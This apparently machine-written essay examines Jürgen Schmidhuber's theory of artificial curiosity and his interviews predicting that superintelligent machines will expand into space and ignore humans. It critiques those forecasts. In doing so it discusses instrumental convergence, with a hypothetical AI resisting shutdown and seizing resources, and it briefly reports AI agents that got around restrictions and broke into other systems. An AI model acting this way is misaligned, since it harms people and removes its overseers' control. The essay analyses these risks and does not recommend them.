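# Jürgen Schmidhuber's German-language interviews on superintelligence

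## Schmidhuber and his theory of curious machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born 1963) is a German computer scientist from Munich who works on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. In German-language interviews he has for years forecast superintelligence (*Superintelligenz*), AI that exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task, and has said that such machines will mostly lose interest in people. His work on machines that improve themselves began with his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. According to his *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), the thesis applied genetic programming, a method that breeds computer programs through variation and selection, to itself, so that programs evolved better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above that. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.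 Since 1995 he has been a scientific director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and since 2021 he has also led the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia.

His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that keeps information over long sequences, which he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. Earlier networks of this kind learned poorly from events many steps back because the training signal faded. Hochreiter had analysed that fault in a 1991 thesis under Schmidhuber's supervision. In The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, an interview from about 2023, Schmidhuber says that Google adopted LSTM in 2015 and put it on billions of smartphones. That reach is the main reason German-language media call him a father of modern AI. Deutsche Telekom, for instance, uses the title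 in a short biography and cites the billions of people who use his groups' networks through Google, Apple and other companies. *KI-Boom* (Seyfferth, 2026), published on the German trade site Dr. Web, reports his claim that the AI boom began in Munich in 1991. Schmidhuber argues that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, failed to credit the field's earlier pioneers, including him. LeCun told the New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve", and Schmidhuber has replied with detailed accounts of who published what first.

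### A reward for learning

The theory behind Schmidhuber's forecasts is older than LSTM and began as an answer to an engineering problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring a numerical reward. If the designer rewards only the finished task, such as reaching the exit of a maze, the program may wander for a very long time without a reward to learn from. A common remedy around 1990 was to let the program act at random. Schmidhuber instead proposed artificial curiosity, which rewards a learning system for finding things from which it can still learn.

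The design has two learning parts and runs even if nobody supplies a task. A world model predicts what the system will observe next, based on its observations so far and the action it is about to take. A controller chooses the actions. In each round, the controller picks an action, the model makes its prediction, and the environment responds. The model then compares its prediction with the observation and adjusts itself to err less in similar cases. The controller receives a reward that depends on the model's performance, and adjusts itself towards actions that bring more reward.

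The system's behavior depends on the rule for that reward. The first version dates from 1990 and appeared in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). Under its rule, the controller received a larger reward when the model made a larger error. Schmidhuber's later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), describes this as a contest in which the model's loss is the controller's gain. The controller seeks situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns to predict them, its error falls, the reward disappears, and the controller moves on, which is what "boredom" means in the theory.

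The rule works in a world without chance. But a system placed in front of a television showing white noise may never leave, because the model keeps making large errors and the controller keeps getting rewarded for them. A regularity too complicated for the model to learn would trap the system in the same way. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identified this flaw and changed the rule to reward the controller for the model's improvement rather than for its errors.

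To put this into practice, he added a network that estimates how wrong the world model is likely to be in a given situation. After each observation the network updates its estimate, and the controller's reward is the old estimate minus the new one. In front of the noisy television the estimate rises to a high value and stays there, so the controller then gets no reward. The controller's goal is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

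Reiner Wahnsiedler carried out the paper's one small experiment. An agent moved about in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and its world model had to learn to predict them. Success was measured by the model's total squared error on the deterministic reactions, the only ones it could learn to predict. Under the curiosity rule, that error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. This is decent evidence that choosing experiments works better than acting blindly, but thin evidence for anything more, since "up to ten times" is the best case and the comparison was with random search, not the 1990 rule. The case for rewarding improvement rather than error rests on the television argument, which is convincing without an experiment.

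### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) measures improvement in bits. He treats prediction and compression as nearly the same skill. Someone who can predict most of a record only has to store the rule that makes the predictions and a list of the places where it goes wrong. The better the rule, the shorter the whole description. Newton's law of gravity takes up very little space and shortens the description of any number of falling apples. Einstein's general relativity shortens it further because it also covers many of the deviations from Newton's predictions.

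Let *h* be the complete history of what the system has observed and done, and let *L*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits that a model *p* needs to reproduce that history exactly. When learning turns the old model into a new one, the curiosity reward is

*r* = *L*(*p*_old, *h*) − *L*(*p*_new, *h*).

The reward at each step is the description length of the history under the old model minus its description length under the new one. Schmidhuber calls this difference compression progress.

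The length *L* includes the model itself, so a rule that takes more bits to state than it saves does not count as progress. Both lengths must also cover the same history, including the newest observations. Suppose the old model described yesterday's history in 800 bits and would need another 100 for today's observations, while the new model describes the full history in 850. The length of the full history falls from 900 bits to 850, so the system receives a reward of 50. Comparing 850 with the old 800 would make the new model look worse.

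Suppose a robot watches a lamp and records at each of 1,000 moments whether it is on or off. Without a rule, the record takes 1,000 bits. The robot's model then finds a rough pattern, and the pattern and its exceptions together take 800 bits. A refinement reduces this to 790, after which there is nothing left to find. A second lamp flickers at random, so no rule shortens its record.

| What happens | Bits under the old model | Bits under the new model | Reward |
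|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds a pattern in the first lamp | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| The model refines the pattern | 800 | 790 | 10 |
| The first lamp holds nothing more to learn | 790 | 790 | 0 |
| The second lamp flickers at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Boredom follows from this definition. The rewards for the first lamp, 200 and 10, add up to 210, which is the first description length of 1,000 bits minus the last of 790. The total reward for any fixed record is likewise its first description length minus its last, because the lengths in between cancel. The last length cannot be less than the record's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the total reward is limited. Once the system has earned all of it, further attention to that record earns nothing, and a controller that maximises reward has a reason to look elsewhere. The system cannot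 increase the total by forgetting and relearning. If the model lost its rule for the lamp and the description went back to 1,000 bits, the reward would be −210, which would cancel the 210 earned by relearning the rule.

The formula does not supply a controller good enough to act on it. The controller has to anticipate that the reward for a familiar thing shrinks with every visit. This is hard, and Schmidhuber notes that the standard learning algorithms do not guarantee optimal behaviour here. The reward may also come long after the action that led to it, because calculating it requires measuring both models against the entire history. No computer could carry out the theoretically best way to choose actions in finite time.

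Under this definition, a dark room and a screen full of white noise are equally dull, because the description of the room is already as short as it can be and the description of the noise can never be shortened. Data are interesting when they still look irregular but contain a pattern the learner can find. The 2008 paper uses choosing a song as an everyday example. A song one has just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and a very strange one with an unfamiliar rhythm seems arbitrary. The best choice is somewhat surprising but familiar enough for the listener to catch on quickly.

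It follows that things are interesting only to a particular learner at a particular time. The digits of π are an example. They look random to any learner that only counts how often each digit follows another, although a short program can compute all of them. A learner that cannot find the program gets no more reward from π than from noise. A learner that finds it gets a very large reward at first, but none after knowing it for years.

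### From a built-in reward to a forecast

Schmidhuber meant the formula to describe people as well as robots. In the 2008 paper he applies it to infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians, and treats both science and art as by-products of the drive for compression progress. His evidence about people was modest. In 2005, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi had found that a related measure, the amount by which an observation changes a learner's probabilities, explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches did. Much of the rest was anecdote, such as his memory of learning to juggle three balls as an adult and noticing an "idiotic grin" in the mirror whenever he made progress. As a theory of human curiosity, the idea was still an attractive hypothesis, and he proposed testing it by asking people to predict sequences with a hidden pattern and checking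 whether their pleasure is greatest when their predictions improve fastest.

In machines, by contrast, the designer decides whether to include curiosity. The paper splits the total reward into an external part, which the designer ties to some task, and a curiosity part, and suggests adding the two. Where external rewards are rare and computing power is limited, Schmidhuber considers curiosity so widely useful that designers should build it in rather than wait for the system to discover its value. He acknowledges that this assumes a better explanation of the past can only help, and that he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

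The same paper connects curiosity with his older interest in self-improvement. It proposes compression progress as the goal of a Gödel machine, his 2003 design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal. In theory, he already had a machine that could keep improving itself, with no fixed limit, in order to learn more. *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, by Graziano, Glasmachers, Schmidhuber and others, still treats the curious machine as an instrument of human science. It argues for exploration by autonomous machines because crewed missions are disproportionately expensive and risky.

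In *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber calls the model's measured progress the agent's "fun" and credits his programs with "an intrinsic desire to explore the world". Each term stands for a number in a program that somebody wrote. In the interviews, he goes from these terms to predicting what superintelligent machines will want, and his choice of words makes that step look shorter than it is. He told BCG, the consulting firm, in a 2017 interview in English that such machines "will be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs".

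The formula describes how a system behaves if it maximises compression progress. It does not show whether the builders of a superintelligence will give it that goal, whether the goal would outweigh whatever else they train it to do, or how soon such a machine would run out of things to learn from people. It is an extrapolation to go from the curious learner of 1991, in its world of 100 states, to the goals of machines that surpass humans at practically everything.

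## Interviews before 2023: machines that leave for space and lose interest in people

Schmidhuber told interviewers what superintelligent machines would want years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. He used the same few examples in German and English, but the longest versions of his argument from this period are in English.

### The interviews in order of date

Berke Barnabásné's *Az intelligens robotokat lenyűgözi majd az élet* (2017) digests one of the earlier interviews for Hungarian readers of a library journal. The title means "Intelligent robots will be fascinated by life", a headline the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* used in 2015. But the digest gives Schmidhuber's age as 53 and mentions a recent New York Times article about him, so its quotations probably date from the end of 2016. It does not name the original interviewer.

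Schmidhuber says there that the development will begin harmlessly, with software that keeps learning and asks its own questions. A baby does the same when it drops things, watches them fall and listens to the noise, which makes it a small scientist. Robots that learn to grasp objects through play could do thousands of jobs. But he says a curious robot that nobody stops will learn everything it can and will sooner or later carry out complicated experiments.

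He told an English-speaking audience at the WIRED2016 conference where this would lead. According to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, he predicted "trillions of self-replicating robot factories" in the asteroid belt by 2050, and said AI would colonise the galaxy a few million years later. (The article's title runs the two dates together.)

In April 2017 Deutsche Telekom published a video interview with Schmidhuber, accompanied by an English text. The interviewer asked what he would say to people who worry about robots that never tire or go hungry and might make better employees, or even better bosses. He replied that robots do get hungry, because they have to secure their battery supply, and that they try to avoid pain. He said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something capable of replacing him, and that he was not worried. Machines cleverer than people "in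 every respect worth mentioning" would end humanity's time at the summit of creation (in the German idiom, *Krone der Schöpfung*, the crown of creation), which he did not think a desirable place anyway. They would spread into space, where most of the resources are, and could eventually colonise the whole Milky Way, which humans never could. He said people should be delighted to play a part in the universe's next step towards greater complexity.

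He concluded that nobody else had reason to worry either. This does not follow, because someone who fears for their job or their grandchildren can agree that the process is magnificent and still worry about what it will do to them. Elsewhere he gave a more practical reason. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial intelligence* cites an interview in which he said 95 percent of AI research aims to make human lives longer, easier and healthier. But that claim is about what people are building now, while the forecast is about machines that have stopped working for people.

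The ant comparison also appeared in two English-language interviews that year. 2LUXURY2's *Jürgen Schmidhuber on the robot future* (2017) reposts the headline of Philip Oltermann's Guardian piece of 18 April: "They will pay as much attention to us as we do to ants". In the other interview, Philipp Gerbert of BCG asked Schmidhuber whether superintelligence might be dangerous, and whether people could or should slow its development. Schmidhuber answered that most beings are interested in those similar to themselves, because they can work with them or compete against them. Politicians watch other politicians, he said, and frogs watch other frogs. He added that people do not kill all ants just because people are smarter, and that the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as the humans. He did not say whether people could or should slow the development of superintelligence.

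In December 2017 the Indian newspaper The Hindu published *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an English interview conducted in Berlin. In it, Schmidhuber says that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they do not understand life and civilisation, but that in the long run they will care much more about others of their kind and will emigrate. The headline describes only the first phase, so it seems to contradict the Guardian's headline about ants, which describes the second.

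He described both phases at more length, again in English, in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman, an AI researcher, asked whether superintelligent systems might swallow up civilisation, and brought up the ants himself. Schmidhuber replied that the machines would be scientists, fascinated at first by life and by their own origins in human civilisation. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said. In the terms of his theory, life stops offering much compression progress once a machine has found the rules behind it. Other machines would then be the most interesting sources of information. He concluded cautiously that, "at least in the long run", there seemed to be "some sort of protection" in their lack of interest.

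The magazine chrismon (2019), which has close ties to Germany's Protestant church, interviewed Schmidhuber for the February 2019 issue of its extended edition, chrismon plus. A year later he presented the forecast in Aying, a farming village south of Munich, at the invitation of a local voters' association. MRK-Blog's *Super lecture by AI luminary Schmidhuber* (2020) reports him as saying that an AI does not die, so it does not think in finite terms, and "if one lets it" it will turn to space to see what it can discover after many, many years. The condition "if one lets it" may be the blogger's own, because it does not fit Schmidhuber's earlier statement on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he found it "inconceivable" that the machines would not expand. Much of the evening in Aying was about more immediate issues, such as a tax on robots to support people whose work they take over.

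By the end of 2022, Schmidhuber had made the forecast part of his account of the whole field. *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (Schmidhuber, 2022) ends by placing AI in a history that runs from the Big Bang to a time when the universe is many times older than it is now.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the interviews yield this argument:

1. Advanced AIs will be curious and will set their own goals.
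2. Almost all the matter and energy they could use lies away from Earth.
3. So they will expand into space.
4. Beings pay attention chiefly to others like themselves.
5. So the AIs will largely ignore humans.

To be reassuring, it also needs a sixth step: machines that ignore people will not harm them.

The first premise covers two different claims. In Schmidhuber's theory, a curious learner invents its own experiments, but its designer chooses the reward behind them. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, an undated English piece, he says the AI civilisation "is going to set its own goals", but his theory supports this only for intermediate goals. His own business example counts against the broader claim. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people would one day teach a robot to assemble a smartphone by showing it and talking to it, and that the robot would then find faster methods by itself. He would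 then "stop his learning algorithm and make a million copies and sell it". Factory owners would want the trained robot, so someone else would have to leave the curiosity running.

Somebody would probably build a machine that never stops investigating, since a research laboratory would like to have one. A few such machines are enough for step 3, because they can start an expansion. But step 5 requires practically all powerful machines to end up uninterested in Earth, and a single exception with other goals could do great damage.

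Premise 2 is correct about energy. Schmidhuber says the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more sunlight than Earth, which is about right, since Earth covers roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. The premise is less clearly correct about matter. The asteroid belt, where he puts the robot factories, has only about 3 percent of the Moon's mass, while Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. He usually contrasts space with the "biosphere", the thin layer where things live, which places the rock under people's feet among the resources outside. But machines that came for that rock would not be leaving people alone. Asteroids do have the advantage of weak gravity, which makes it easier to carry material away.

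In step 3, AIs would spread by radio. Because an AI is software, it can travel as a signal at the speed of light to any place that has a receiver, as programs already travel between laboratories. The first receiver in each place has to arrive by spacecraft, which is slower, so the speed of the spacecraft limits how fast the frontier can advance. This may help explain why his estimates for the galaxy differ so much, from a few million years in 2016 to a few hundred thousand in the TelecomTV piece. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the shorter estimate would require spacecraft that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

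On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber went further and said the machines would fill the entire visible universe within a few multiples of its present age. Standard cosmology rules that out because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. More than nine in ten of the galaxies now visible in principle are already too far away for a signal sent today ever to reach them.

If intelligence almost inevitably spreads across galaxies, astronomers might expect to see signs of it, but no other civilisation seems to have spread this way. Schmidhuber had worried about this since boyhood. He first wondered whether the huge empty regions between clusters of galaxies were civilisations using up the light of their stars, but gave the idea up when he learned that gravity explains those regions. He then considered dark matter, the invisible mass that holds galaxies together, as a sign of civilisations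 too efficient to waste any light, but he could not explain why our own galaxy still had visible stars. He now finds it plausible that humans are the first, at least within a few hundred million light years. That would explain the lack of signs, but it leaves the forecast resting on a single case, Earth, where the expansion has not yet happened.

Premise 4 is the weakest if taken as a general rule. Some people spend their careers studying frogs or ants, and farmers pay close attention to cattle and wheat. People pay attention to what is useful to them, whether or not it resembles them. The premise also does not come from the theory of curiosity, which does not involve similarity. Schmidhuber has two separate reasons for expecting machines to lose interest in people. He expects them to finish understanding people, and to have more to gain or lose from each other.

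The first reason also has a gap. Machines would run out of things to learn only if the human record were fixed, and a living civilisation adds to its record every day. Machines that knew every law of biology could still find something new in next year's music. They would stop looking only if they could predict the music too, or if other machines had become so much more rewarding that human novelty was not worth the time. The second possibility seems more likely, and it is the one Schmidhuber described to Fridman. Step 5 is therefore reasonable for machines driven mainly by curiosity.

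### Ignored and still in the way

None of this establishes the sixth step, as the ant comparison shows. Stephen Hawking, answering questions on Reddit in 2015, pointed out that people planning a hydroelectric dam don't hate ants, but the water still covers the anthill. Machines indifferent to people would have no motive to be cruel to them, but also no motive to take care not to harm them. Many ants still exist, but that doesn't help the colony under the dam, and people would presumably want more assurance than that some of them will survive.

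Schmidhuber came closest to answering the anthill objection in The Hindu. Asked whether humans could go extinct like the Neanderthals, he said no, arguing that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are lots of frogs, and being smarter does not create a desire to exterminate them. He then conceded that humans are responsible for the "accidental extermination" of many species, including some they never knew existed. At least, he added, there would be no silly conflict as in the Schwarzenegger films or *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains. He called that the stupidest plot ever, since a brain yields about thirty watts and keeping the body alive takes far more power. He is right about *The Matrix*, but his remark about accidental extermination concedes the main point, because the anthill objection is about extinction by accident.

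According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, the accident should be expected, because agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess well. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but it can't win games if it is switched off. More computing power would let it look further ahead, and computing power takes energy and materials. So unless its goals also include something that restrains it, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire whatever it can use, including things that belong to others.

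A curious machine fits this pattern at least as well as a chess robot. More computing power helps it find more regularities, more instruments bring in more data, and it learns nothing while switched off. Schmidhuber accepts the part about resources. His hungry robot securing its battery supply is a small example, and he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that an AI civilisation needs matter and energy to compute and to build more robots. Step 3 depends on this, because machines that did not want more resources would have much less reason to go to the asteroids. But wanting more resources also gives them a reason to take what is on Earth.

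He also told The Hindu that we should fear those who share our goals when we have to fight each other for them, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. This weakens his reassurance, because instrumental convergence implies that people and machines will share such goals even if their ultimate aims have nothing in common, since both need energy, land and metals. What remains of the reassurance depends on premise 2, that there is so much more in space that nobody needs to fight over Earth.

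### Whether space makes Earth not worth taking

This argument has some merit. Solar panels in orbit can work without interruption from night or weather, and machines do not need air. They would also meet human resistance on Earth, but not on asteroids. For a civilisation that already collected most of the Sun's output, the share that reaches Earth would be negligible.

But the machines will start on Earth, where the power stations, chip factories and launch sites are. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. If a machine industry began at that level and kept doubling, after about thirteen doublings it would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth provides, and only after another thirty-one would it need the whole output of the Sun. The enormous supply in space matters most for the later doublings, but the danger to people lies in the first thirteen,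 which could happen on the ground or in orbit depending on what is cheaper at the time. An indifferent machine will cover a desert or a farming region with solar panels if that is the quickest way to pay for the first thousand launches.

Abundance does not by itself make anyone generous, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, used a comparison with money in a 2024 essay. Earth's share of the Sun's light is proportional to about 77 dollars out of a fortune of 170 billion, and a man with that fortune does not give 77 dollars to whoever asks. Machines that surrounded the Sun with collectors could freeze Earth without ever landing on it if they left no gap for sunlight to reach it.

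The small number can also support the opposite conclusion, because a machine that cared even slightly about people would spare Earth if that meant giving up so little. This is the best case for Schmidhuber's optimism, but it depends on machines caring about people, and he argues only that they will lose interest in them. Their early fascination with people isn't enough, because it gives them a reason to keep people around for study, and some kinds of study harm the people studied.

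In the Telekom, BCG and Hindu interviews, Schmidhuber did not discuss which resources the machines would use first, and the protection he described to Fridman was for the long run. When The Hindu asked whether AI could learn a moral code, he answered that people would have to teach it as they teach children, by letting it explore and correcting it when it does harm. His example was a curious child who burns ants with a lens and stops because its parents punish it. He added that nobody can "prove or predict" that pupils smarter than their parents will always do the right thing.

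## Interviews since 2023: his answer to warnings of extinction

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within months, journalists who used to ask AI researchers about jobs were asking whether the technology would kill everyone. Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune on 2 May that Geoffrey Hinton had described a "nightmare scenario" in which such chatbots start to seek power. Four weeks later Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both men are among the Turing Award winners whom Schmidhuber accuses of ignoring earlier work, and he now also disagreed with them about the future of the field.

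### From Munich to *Der Spiegel*

In *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*, a Nomad Magazine interview from about 2023, the journalist Andrian Kreye reminded Schmidhuber that he had always wanted to create something smarter than himself. Kreye asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could be that thing. Schmidhuber answered that he had predicted since the 1970s that it could happen within his lifetime. He said many fellow computer scientists had thought it would take far longer, perhaps millennia, but a lot of them had recently changed their minds. When Kreye asked which uses of AI would bring the most benefit, Schmidhuber began with medicine and recalled that in 2012 his group's neural network was the first to win a cancer detection competition. The magazine published the interview in English, although Schmidhuber had just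 given a guest talk in Munich.

In June 2023 Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, released a debate with Schmidhuber in German and English versions. In its announcement, which Universität Hamburg (2023) reproduced, the broadcaster mentioned the researchers who feared extinction and asked whether machines were "poised to take control". The other guests were the Berlin AI professor Raúl Rojas, the ethicist Judith Simon, who sits on the German Ethics Council, and the broadcaster's technology correspondent Janosch Delcker. An undated German podcast episode is titled "Leben wir wirklich in einer Matrix?!" ("Do we really live in a Matrix?!"). Schmidhuber was already interested in this question in the 1990s, when he argued that a short program might compute the whole universe.

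The most substantial German article to quote Schmidhuber in 2026 is about machines that improve themselves. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the unofficial English translation of a *Der Spiegel* piece of 30 July, quotes him as saying that the only limits are "the speed of light and the available computing power". He does not discuss extinction there. His answers to the warnings are recorded mainly in English, and all four arguments below come from English sources.

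### Four reasons for calm

The first is commercial pressure for friendly AI, which Schmidhuber cites in an English interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe from about the end of 2024, according to a summary on the podcast site VoiceRank. People pay for systems that help them, and a company whose systems harm its customers will lose those customers, so developers have a reason to build systems that people like.

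That pressure exists, but it works only on what buyers can observe and care about. A buyer can see that a program is polite and finishes its work, but this doesn't show how the program would act if it had far more power. No single customer has much reason to pay extra to prevent a harm that would fall on everybody. OpenAI has as strong a commercial interest in trustworthy products as any company, yet in 2026 it disclosed several incidents in which its agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got around restrictions or broke into other organisations' systems.

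Schmidhuber could reply that such incidents embarrass a company, which then repairs the fault, much as airlines became safer after crashes. But airlines also had regulators who could ground a plane. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants similar oversight for AI. In Handelsblatt's *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), he says companies working towards superintelligence should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. A larger problem with the airline comparison is that a company could not learn from a disaster that destroyed it.

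Schmidhuber's own forecast further limits the commercial argument. In the Scarfe interview he expects a transition from AGIs that serve as tools to AGIs with their own goals. Market pressure applies to the tools because someone has to sell them, but it would not apply to a machine civilisation in the asteroid belt, which would have no customers. So even if the argument is right, it covers only the years before the future he predicts. *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), the published summary of his English talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, mentions the importance of aligning AI goals with human values, which suggests that he does not expect the market alone to ensure this alignment.

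His second argument is that hydrogen bombs are more dangerous than AI. He told the Guardian in May 2023, also in English, that he worried much more about the old danger of nuclear bombs than about the new dangers of AI. The bombs already exist, a few people can launch them, and a large nuclear war could wreck civilisation within hours, even without AI.

All of this can be true without making AI any safer. If one disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and a second, independent one has a 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one is almost 8 percent, and knowing which is more likely doesn't reduce that total. The risks from AI and nuclear weapons may not be independent either, since an AI that gives generals false warnings or finds hidden submarines could make nuclear war more likely. It is also unclear whether nuclear weapons are the greater extinction risk, because a nuclear war would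 probably leave survivors. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI with the wrong goals. These are his own judgements, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away will put the risk from AI much lower. The best version of Schmidhuber's argument is that governments can worry about only so many things and should start with the weapons that already exist. But governments have at least negotiated treaties and inspections for nuclear weapons, so the comparison hardly supports leaving AI alone.

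In the Scarfe interview Schmidhuber also rejects the idea of one all-powerful superintelligence. He expects many AIs with different goals to compete and collaborate intensely in something like an ecology. That is plausible, since many companies and countries are building AI and none wants to depend on a rival's system. It is reassuring if the other AIs would resist a dangerous one. He had told the Guardian something similar about people, saying that those who oppose bad actors have access to the same tools.

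A balance of power protects the parties to it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers, each wary of the others, agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Rival machines could also reach a settlement among themselves at the expense of people. Or they could fight, and competition would give each of them a stronger reason to grab resources first (the problem of instrumental convergence again). Diversity helps people only if some of the powerful AIs want to protect them and are strong enough to do it. Schmidhuber seems to expect this. According to VoiceRank, he now thinks AI scientists will be so fascinated by their own origins that they will want to protect life. In 2018 he had seen only "some sort of protection" in their indifference. But then people's safety depends on the AIs' wish to protect them, and having many AIs only improves the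 odds that at least one has it.

In his fourth argument, Schmidhuber responds to a different fear, that a few companies will control AI and through it everyone else. A forum post titled *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes him as saying, in English, that an AI data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. Small, cheap computers running efficient open-source software (which anyone may use and change) will then do what the large data centres do now, he says, and "everyone will own cheap but powerful and transparent AI".

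The price forecast implies a tenfold drop every five years. This agrees with his own history of the subject, in which computing cost about 100 million times as much in 1987 as in 2026, a fall of eight factors of ten in 39 years. If the trend continues, the hardware in a $500 billion data centre would cost $5,000, the price of a good home computer, in another forty years. Better software would shorten the wait, perhaps by a lot. Sakana AI (2026) reported that David Ha, the head of the Japanese company, similarly called foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history when he spoke in Tokyo in October 2026.

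Falling prices do not close the gap, though, because they fall for the big companies too. Someone with $500 billion can buy 100 million times as much computing as someone with $5,000, whatever a unit of it costs. This gap hardly matters for translating a letter or reading an X-ray, because beyond some point more computing adds little, and Schmidhuber's optimism seems justified for such tasks. But it matters a great deal in contests, such as those between an attacker and a defender, or between two laboratories racing to build self-improving machines.

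The argument is also awkward as an answer to warnings of extinction. A company can withdraw a dangerous product, but nobody can recall software that millions of people have copied, and anyone with a copy can train away its safeguards. Customer pressure would not affect those people. Openness does let many more experts look for faults, as Schmidhuber might reply, but even though they can inspect every number in an open model, they can't reliably work out its goals from those numbers. Cheap open AI would be good protection against a monopoly, but it may well increase the risk of losing control.

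### His dates, and the robots they depend on

Schmidhuber's forecasts for superhuman AI have been fairly steady. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), he observed that the intervals between the most important events in history seem to halve each time, which would end the series around 2040. He conceded that this pattern might be an illusion, because people remember the distant past in less detail. In December 2017, The Hindu reported his prediction that machines smarter than humans would emerge within two decades, or by about 2037. The prediction he repeated to Kreye, "within my lifetime", is looser. He was born in 1963, so an average lifespan would take him into the 2040s.

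These dates once made him an outlier among his colleagues, but by late 2026 they looked rather cautious. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told *Der Spiegel* that he put the chance of self-improving AI at around 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised more than $650 million to build such a system, so he has an interest in short forecasts. He was also predicting self-improvement, which many researchers regard as the shortest route to superintelligence, rather than superintelligence itself. Still, his 50 percent forecast is for 2031, about six years before the end of the period Schmidhuber had given *The Hindu*.

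Schmidhuber told *Der Spiegel* that things will get exciting when AI "leaves the world behind the screens". Once robots can operate the tools and machines that only people can operate now, he said, they can build more robots, leading to a "civilization of machines" whose members copy and improve themselves. He called self-improving hardware "the ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence".

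Schmidhuber makes the same distinction in his technical note of September 2026. He describes true recursive self-improvement as a learning algorithm that is written in a language able to express any computation, can change its own code in any way, and runs inside a framework that keeps only the useful changes. He writes that such software has become practical because computing is so cheap, but that "full" recursive self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

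It is debatable whether the software half is solved. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If the framework cannot distinguish useful changes from useless ones, the loop may stall after the first round. Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine avoids this by requiring a proof that each change is useful, but such proofs are very hard to construct, so in practice designers use tests instead, which can miss problems.

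If Schmidhuber's hardware condition holds and machines need robot factories before they can really take off, people should see the factories going up and have time to react. Relying on this would not be very safe, however, since a capable program could use existing factories and pay people to run them, or do serious damage through computer networks alone. His condition concerns the growth of a machine civilisation, and the harm people fear could come well before that.

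According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), Schmidhuber became the company's Chief Scientific Advisor on 24 September 2026, alongside his existing posts, and will help to guide its laboratory for recursive self-improvement. The laboratory's stated aim is to set off a compounding cycle of discoveries that improve machine intelligence. In the announcement he says the future of intelligence is "physical AI powered by World Models", that is, robots with a predictive model like the one in his 1990 curiosity design. He is now helping to build the kind of system whose safety interviewers ask him about, which is relevant to how much weight his reassurances deserve.

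### The German-language debate of 2026

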